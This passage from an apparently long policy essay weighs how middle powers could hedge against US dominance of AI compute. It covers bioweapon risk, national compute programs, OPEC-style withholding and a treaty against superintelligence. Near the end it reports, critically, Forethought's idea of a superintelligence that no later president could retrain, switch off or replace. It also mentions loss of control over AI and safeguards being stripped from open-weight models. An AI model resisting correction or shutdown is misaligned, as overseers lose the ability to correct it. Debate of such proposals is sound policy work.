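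- It becomes harder to prevent harm from technologies that favor the attacker, such as bioweapons.
- Efforts to wake up middle powers could bring superintelligence sooner.

Bioweapons are the clearest case against spreading AI capability because an attack can cost much less than a defense against it. Someone who released a dangerous pathogen could kill people long before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine. Scher and colleagues expect AI to help create at least one threat of this kind that better defenses cannot handle. If they are right, safety depends on every developer of a capable model keeping it from people who would misuse it, and one failure could be enough for an attack.

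Some allied programs make such failures harder to correct. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, but SK Telecom cannot recall downloaded copies of A.X K1, and a user who can change a model can usually remove its safeguards. India is supporting many more developers while setting aside very little of its AI budget for safety.

For now, allied countries' own models add very little danger. Anyone who wanted help with a pathogen could already download stronger open-weight models from China. Even if South Korea's frontier program reached its goal, it would only match models that are already public.

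That will change if developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match Grok 4 in 2028 with about a 27th of the operations that xAI used in 2025, and a large gigafactory in its first phase would need about 15 days instead of 413. This assumes that European developers' methods are as good as the leaders'. By then, many private companies could also match Grok 4. But a site that never catches up with the frontier could still train a model capable enough to be dangerous.

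Rules on testing and release would address this danger more directly than limits on who may own chips. The EU already has some, since its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. A European developer would reach that threshold in about eight days at the same gigafactory, so any serious attempt to train a frontier model there would come under those rules.

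### Which hedges carry the most risk

The table orders four kinds of hedge from the least to the most dangerous, judged by what would happen if each succeeded.

| Hedge | Example | Main danger | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference capacity at home | India's subsidized chips | the owner could switch the chips to training | a public register and inspections |
| A shared training center | the pooled project in the 2025 *Blueprint* | one more developer at the frontier | safety rules and inspectors before training starts |
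| National frontier projects | South Korea's program from 2027 | several more developers, each under pressure to justify its cost | common tests before release |
| Turning to Chinese suppliers | selling chipmaking machines to China, or buying Huawei's chips | chips that allies cannot track, and a divided coalition | reliable access to American chips and models |

Inference capacity is the safest kind of computing to build, but it still carries some risk because the H100s used to answer the public's questions can also train models. Processors built mainly for inference, such as those from South Korea's Rebellions and FuriosaAI, would reduce that risk. They would also reduce dependence on Nvidia, so they are an unusual case in which the same choice improves both safety and the hedge.

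It is less certain whether a shared training center would be safer than separate national projects. A shared center would add one developer to the race, while national projects might add several, and governments that share a site can monitor one another. But a shared center is the only allied project with a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. If its members agreed on safety rules only after they had spent the money, it could be more dangerous than South Korea's program, which may never reach the frontier.

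Allies could turn to Chinese suppliers in very different ways. A Japanese company that downloads Alibaba's Qwen and runs it on its own servers gives China no chips and hides nothing from inspectors. A government that bought thousands of Huawei processors would have computing power outside the American licensing system, and its payments would help Huawei expand. This could not happen on a large scale soon because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Allied sales of chipmaking equipment to China would be much worse because they would remove that limit on Huawei's production.

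Chinese chips rank last only if the safety plan is an American-led coalition. Under an agreement like the one MIRI has proposed, the United States and China would both track chips, and Huawei's would face the same controls as Nvidia's. The greatest danger would then come from a national frontier project in a country that refused to join.

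## Whether allied computing can restrain the United States

People who want to keep advanced compute in few hands mostly trust the United States to watch for danger. Defenders of hedging ask who would watch the United States. If one state held nearly all advanced compute and its political system failed, nobody outside it could correct the failure. Forethought calls this a "single point of failure" and lists it first among the reasons to strengthen middle powers.

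How much it matters to restrain the United States depends on how powerful AI becomes. If AI stays an important technology like cloud computing, an unreliable United States would just be a bad supplier. Superintelligence would be far more dangerous in the wrong hands. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's claim that superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) name three dangers of a race to build it: war between great powers, loss of control over AI, and concentrated power.

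AI could also make a political failure more likely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that authoritarian rulers have always needed skilled workers, who may demand rights, and soldiers, who may become a rival power. Automation and AI surveillance could weaken both of these checks on rulers. The researchers make this argument about states such as China, but an elected leader who wanted to escape the courts could use the same tools.

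Allies might want to restrain the United States in two situations. Washington might put pressure on them, for example by cutting off models to win a trade dispute, and they would need to be able to refuse its demands. Or an American government might abuse its power over Americans, and allies would need influence inside the United States. Most proposals for allied compute concern pressure on allies.

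### A fallback for when access ends

*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026), a paper from the Portulans Institute in Washington and Bruegel in Brussels, makes the most modest proposal. It argues that rules alone protect nobody. In June, the European Union's AI Act and competition laws could not stop Anthropic from withdrawing two models at ninety minutes' notice. The paper proposes that states outside the United States and China add a "deliberately minimal" amount of shared computing, enough to take over critical work, test and run models, and keep going during a disruption.

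García-Herrero and Dutta compare shared allied computers to a spare wheel, which gets a car to the next exit. If the United States cuts off access, a government with no fallback has to accept almost any terms to restore service to its hospitals and tax offices. A government with a fallback can keep them running while it negotiates, and American companies lose its business in the meantime. This makes the threat of a cutoff less useful to Washington. García-Herrero and Dutta claim only that the shared computers would make dependence reversible, since they would still need American chips.

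South Korea and India already have enough chips for this. The EU has public supercomputers but no gigafactory yet.

The models are the weaker part of the fallback. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026) reports how it did when British and American government institutes tested its hacking skills. On a simulated company network with 32 steps to full control, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It finished once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 recent flaws in the V8 software engine, it never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which the best closed models achieved about 20 times.

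The gap is probably smaller for ordinary customers, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. A bank that lost access to Mythos 5 would therefore have a useful but clearly weaker replacement. The replacement would also be Chinese, which may be one reason Woodward and Rogoyski call open-weight models a more politically exposed hedge than people assume. They recommend combining these models with negotiated access guarantees, shared regional computing and better basic security, since most successful intrusions still exploit simple failings.

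Leicht, who writes about middle powers' AI strategies, argues in *Import Imperatives* that customers of an AI exporter need secure domestic computing and a weaker model from a close ally only if the exporter cuts them off. If it only raises prices, they need software that can switch between suppliers. If it only squeezes supply, they need to buy from data centers in several countries. Leicht thinks a country that ran its whole economy on domestic models and chips in peacetime would go broke before it needed them.

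### Hosting American developers

Forethought's plan goes beyond a fallback and has two stages. In the first, middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves rapidly. In the second, they use that leverage to ensure that superintelligence, once built, refuses to help the United States or China crush them. Either stage could be enough on its own.

Much of the first stage is making a cutoff expensive for American companies. Allies would use American AI heavily, buy shares in its developers and host their data centers. In return they would ask for the same commercial terms as American customers and comparable access for their armed forces. Forethought hopes this access would keep allies prosperous, because AI needs factories, skilled workers and trusted brands to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. Allies would prosper this way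 only if competition stopped AI companies from keeping most of the gains.

Hosting is also supposed to strengthen developers against their own government. Forethought cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance. A developer with large sites abroad would have more to bargain with.

Hosting the models in allied countries would probably not have kept them available under the June order. The order applied to Anthropic as an American company, so a data center in Britain would also have had to shut the models off. Hosting could make such an order less likely, because the company would lobby harder against it, but only if the sites held a large enough share of its capacity that losing them would hurt.

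Stargate UAE, with its planned gigawatt for OpenAI, comes closest to that scale. So far, the UAE has mostly received permission to import chips, and Washington can reconsider G42's permission in April 2027. Leicht finds that most of these Stargate deals are too limited to supply a whole national economy. He preferred the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal, which had stalled by the time he wrote.

Some American analysts worry about depending on the countries that host American data centers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that today's investments could create dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. But hosts become dependent too. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations told GZERO Media (2026) that a country that adopts American AI infrastructure finds it politically and technically harder to switch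 to Chinese alternatives. Forethought's plan calls for allies to keep a credible Chinese option while hosting American data centers, but hosting them makes that option harder to keep.

Forethought proposes a more drastic arrangement for when governments take superintelligence seriously. Allies would keep sending chips to the United States on the condition that they could destroy American data centers if Washington withdrew access. Any American government seems very unlikely to agree to this.

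### Withholding computing power

A host country can tax and inspect a data center and make its operator work with local partners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect hosts to have a say in which safety tests developers must run. These powers work at any scale, but a company can build elsewhere if a host asks for too much. India has waived taxes on foreign cloud companies until 2047 to attract them.

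Withholding computing capacity would put pressure on the whole market, as OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, does when its members pump less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a single-digit share of the world's AI compute would be enough to do this. *Datacenter Delusions* (Leicht, 2025) suggests about 5%, roughly a major oil power's share of world production in the 2010s. The right figure could be higher, because compute exporters have no cartel, or lower, because nobody can store AI output for a shortage. Leicht notes that an exporter could disguise a squeeze as repairs or an energy shortage.

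Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and 5 percent of that is about 855,000. The table compares the programs with the worldwide total. The last column assumes that total keeps doubling every nine months, as chip sales have been, which would make it 16 times as large in three years.

| Program | Planned size (H100-equivalents) | Share of 17.1 million | Share after three years' growth |
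|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, minimum full size | 600,000 | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| South Korea, all 260,000 Nvidia chips | about 650,000 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Japan (Noetra) | at least 69,000 | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| India, subsidized chips | about 58,000 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| Abu Dhabi campus, first gigawatt | about 1.2 million | 7% | 0.4% |
| Abu Dhabi campus, all 5 gigawatts | about 6 million | 35% | 2% |

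The South Korean and Abu Dhabi figures assume chips as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell, and the Indian figure treats every chip as an H100. Newer chips would raise the Abu Dhabi figures, because they do more computing with the same electricity.

Together the EU, South Korean, Japanese and Indian programs would have about 8% of today's total, which exceeds Leicht's threshold. But most of those chips have not arrived. In three years the same chips would be about 0.5% of the total, and a 5% share would require almost 14 million H100-equivalents. Private data centers in these countries would add to their share, but American companies own many of them.

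The UAE has the best chance of restraining the United States, but even the UAE is behind Leicht's best case of about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026. If the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi open on time with all their chips installed, the campus will have about an eighth of that. Leicht also expected the gigafactories and France's projects to come online in early 2027 with about 2% of the world's compute, but the Commission does not expect a gigafactory to run before mid-2028.

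Using its share of computing as leverage against the United States would be risky for any host. OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to run the Abu Dhabi cluster, and the UAE could stop them by cutting the power, but it would then receive no more American chips. Leicht thinks seizing imported chips would be suicidal in normal times, though a host might change sides in a serious crisis between the United States and China. That possibility should worry Washington, but it would not make American power more accountable.

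Governments can also regulate AI without owning any chips. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* defines an AI middle power as one that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how developers deploy their models, for example through the size of its market. Its regulations bind companies that want to sell there, but not the US Commerce Department, which can order those companies to leave.

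### Buying from one another

In September 2026 Brookings proposed "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would keep independent capacity in the parts of AI that matter most to them and accept dependence in the rest. They would share large training runs, computing, testing and some datasets, but each country would keep control of its own applications.

The main tool is binding, reciprocal public purchasing. A Korean hospital might buy a European system, and a European railway might buy a Japanese one. The supplier gets a large customer, income that banks will lend against, and data from real use. Factories could use federated training to help train a shared model without giving away their secrets. Each factory trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model.

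Brookings recommends starting with AI that controls machines in hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other sensitive places. China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so allies could not win on price. But a regulator may reject a Chinese controller for a power grid however cheap it is.

For chips, Brookings suggests joint emergency stocks, more support for Rapidus and Samsung, and allied processors for inference. It admits that these measures would not close the gap at the frontier. They are meant to make it harder for one supplier or government to stop the coalition's most important systems.

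The cost would be several hundred billion dollars over several years, but Brookings thinks existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions. Joint EU borrowing could fill some of the gap, but changes to the EU's long-term budget need unanimous consent, and the EU is due to start repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028.

No program comes near this scale, and several favor domestic suppliers or users. South Korea's free AI service reserves at least 80% of usage for Korean models, NEDO promises Noetra's model parameters only to users in Japan, and the EU's draft cloud law gives bidders credit for building a European industry. But the draft law also lets the Commission approve providers from other countries for sensitive government work, which could open that work to Japanese and Korean companies.

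### A coalition against superintelligence

Fallbacks, hosting and shared purchasing all assume that the United States will go on developing more powerful AI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers must not let this happen. According to the paper, once AI can do most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. The race would then end in one state dominating all others, humans losing control of AI, or a war that a losing state starts while it still can.

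A middle power could side with a superpower and hope for good treatment, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a major war. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower violated its ally's sovereignty. The argument depends on AI taking over AI research. The paper concedes that the outcome is much harder to predict if progress levels off before then.

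*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a companion paper from December 2025, proposes a treaty among middle powers against superintelligence. Once members had a fifth of world GDP and population, they would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a state crossed agreed limits on AI research, members would jointly impose penalties, up to complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation among them. In extreme cases, they could treat dangerous research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

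Treaty members would adopt a system for verifying limits on AI, such as the one designed by Scher and colleagues, who want the United States and China to lead. But this treaty could start without either country. Its supporters hope that as membership grows, one superpower will join to put its rival at a disadvantage, leaving that rival isolated.

The treaty's leverage would come from markets, so domestic computing would help mainly as insurance, letting members keep basic services running if American companies cut them off. None of the six programs serves this purpose, and the governments behind them have joined Pax Silica, whose members promise to build AI supply chains with the United States.

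The proposal acknowledges that timing is critical. A superpower that thought it was a year or two from superintelligence might accept any temporary economic loss, so economic pressure would have to come early, before most governments see the need for it. The self-defense clause seems more likely to frighten off potential members than to deter Washington, because several of the most likely members depend on the United States for their defense. A credible threat could also start the war that the treaty is meant to prevent.

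### American retaliation and allied disunity

Brookings expects Washington to resist even a careful coalition. The U.S. government could attach new conditions to chip licenses, tighten the rules in cloud contracts, use its defense ties to discourage members, or impose tariffs under Section 232, a law that lets presidents restrict imports on national security grounds. Europe and Japan would be especially exposed before 2028, while they wait for the chips for the gigafactories and Noetra.

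Brookings recommends that a coalition prepare by stockpiling chips, buying from several suppliers and writing software that can move between clouds. The coalition should also present itself as strengthening supply chains, which the San Francisco Declaration's call for members to build capabilities would support. Europe, Japan and South Korea have leverage because they supply chipmaking equipment and memory that American companies need. Chatham House suggests that a middle power make itself indispensable by specializing in one part of the supply chain. Brookings advises against threatening to use such leverage, because a threat would invite the confrontation that allies want to avoid.

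These preparations would help against a chip embargo but would do little if Washington tied AI to military protection, because stockpiles cannot replace American troops in South Korea.

Washington might not need to retaliate against every member, because it could offer one a good bilateral deal and make the others fear being left behind. Forethought's hosting strategy could make this worse, because allies would compete for the same American data centers and access guarantees. Brookings complains that EU governments already compete over where to put computing and whose company should lead.

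García-Herrero and Dutta recognize the related problem that a country with enough computing for itself has a reason to stop sharing it, while still benefiting from the group's bargaining power. They recommend agreeing on rules before building anything and measuring each member's contribution, but admit that this may not be enough. Their model is Airbus, for which Britain built the wings and Spain the tails, and they concede that it was more successful than most joint industrial projects.

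### Hosts that abuse power

Only the UAE has a realistic chance of hosting an OPEC-like share of AI computing, and no elected legislature there can overrule the government. Giving the UAE power over American developers would make the United States answer to a less accountable state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues do not want Washington to rely solely on Gulf monarchies, and an ally worried about American democracy has the same reason for caution.

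Forethought replies that many middle-power democracies look more robust than the United States, so strengthening them would increase the number of powerful democracies. Its plan is meant mainly for Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. This is a good answer in principle, but leaving out the Gulf removes most of the computing in the table. The remaining countries would have enough computing for a fallback but far too little to restrict the world's supply.

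Democratic hosts could also misuse AI. A government that builds its own computing to escape American pressure no longer needs an American company's permission to use AI on its citizens. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance, but only the country's own courts and voters can restrain a ministry running an open-weight model.

### Allied frontier models

Forethought advises middle powers not to try to check American power by building a frontier model that Washington could not withdraw, because they would find it very hard to catch up. Leicht adds that a national AI company can do harm by failing slowly. Whenever ministers worry about AI, someone can tell them that the national project is working on it, and they may force public offices to use its inferior products to keep the company in business.

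Supporters can cite the 2025 *Blueprint*, which estimated that "bridge powers" could probably produce frontier models within a few years if they pooled their computing. Even if that is right, a shared project would add a competitor to the race and would need a steady supply of American chips to stay at the frontier. Leicht prefers a middle course, in which European allies jointly keep a company such as Mistral in business as a fallback, without expecting it to catch up. They could then refuse American demands, though doing so would mean using worse AI.

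### Restraining a government at home

Allied compute gives allies little influence over what an American government does to Americans. About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a president who wanted to use AI for surveillance would not need servers in allied countries. In the Anthropic dispute, the company obtained relief from a federal judge and through its own talks with officials. Japan's finance minister asked for an explanation, but there is no public evidence that allied pressure contributed.

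Allies might still help indirectly. Forethought expects them to favor a democratic United States with several competing AI companies, because both would make their own access more secure. Sales abroad could also help a developer survive a dispute with the Pentagon. But foreign customers are a poor defense against a government that can stop those sales, as the June order did.

Franklin (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the rift between Europe and the United States could make European governments more credible to China. If Europe and China agreed on safety measures, American companies that take safety seriously could point to the agreement as proof that they can be cautious without losing the race. A new American administration might then join after 2028. Franklin calls part of this optimistic. Such an agreement would also do more for AI safety than for American courts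 or elections.

The second stage of Forethought's plan would intervene most in American affairs. Allies would first ask for a pause in AI development. If Washington refused, they would ask it to build superintelligence that will not attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow rich, and would give up only the ability to use superintelligence against other countries in these ways, which it may not want anyway.

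The promise would be binding only if no later president could retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it with a more obedient one. The United States would have to permanently hand much of its military and political power to AI. Allies would also have to verify that no group of Americans could overpower the system, a task Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

Tom Davidson also posted his plan as *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, and readers there raised several objections. One feared that encouraging middle powers to play the United States off against China would lead to chaos, and could not see how a handover to AI could come soon enough to reassure allies without being reckless. Another argued that middle powers should fight for a long ban on such systems.

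A smaller request may be more useful. Forethought suggests that allies demand to see developers' rules for the AI systems the US government uses, and press for military AI that obeys international law. Rules that also required these systems to obey American courts would protect Americans as well as allies. The US government could refuse, and allies have no computing program that would make it agree. Forethought urges allies to start now because their leverage will shrink as the American lead grows.
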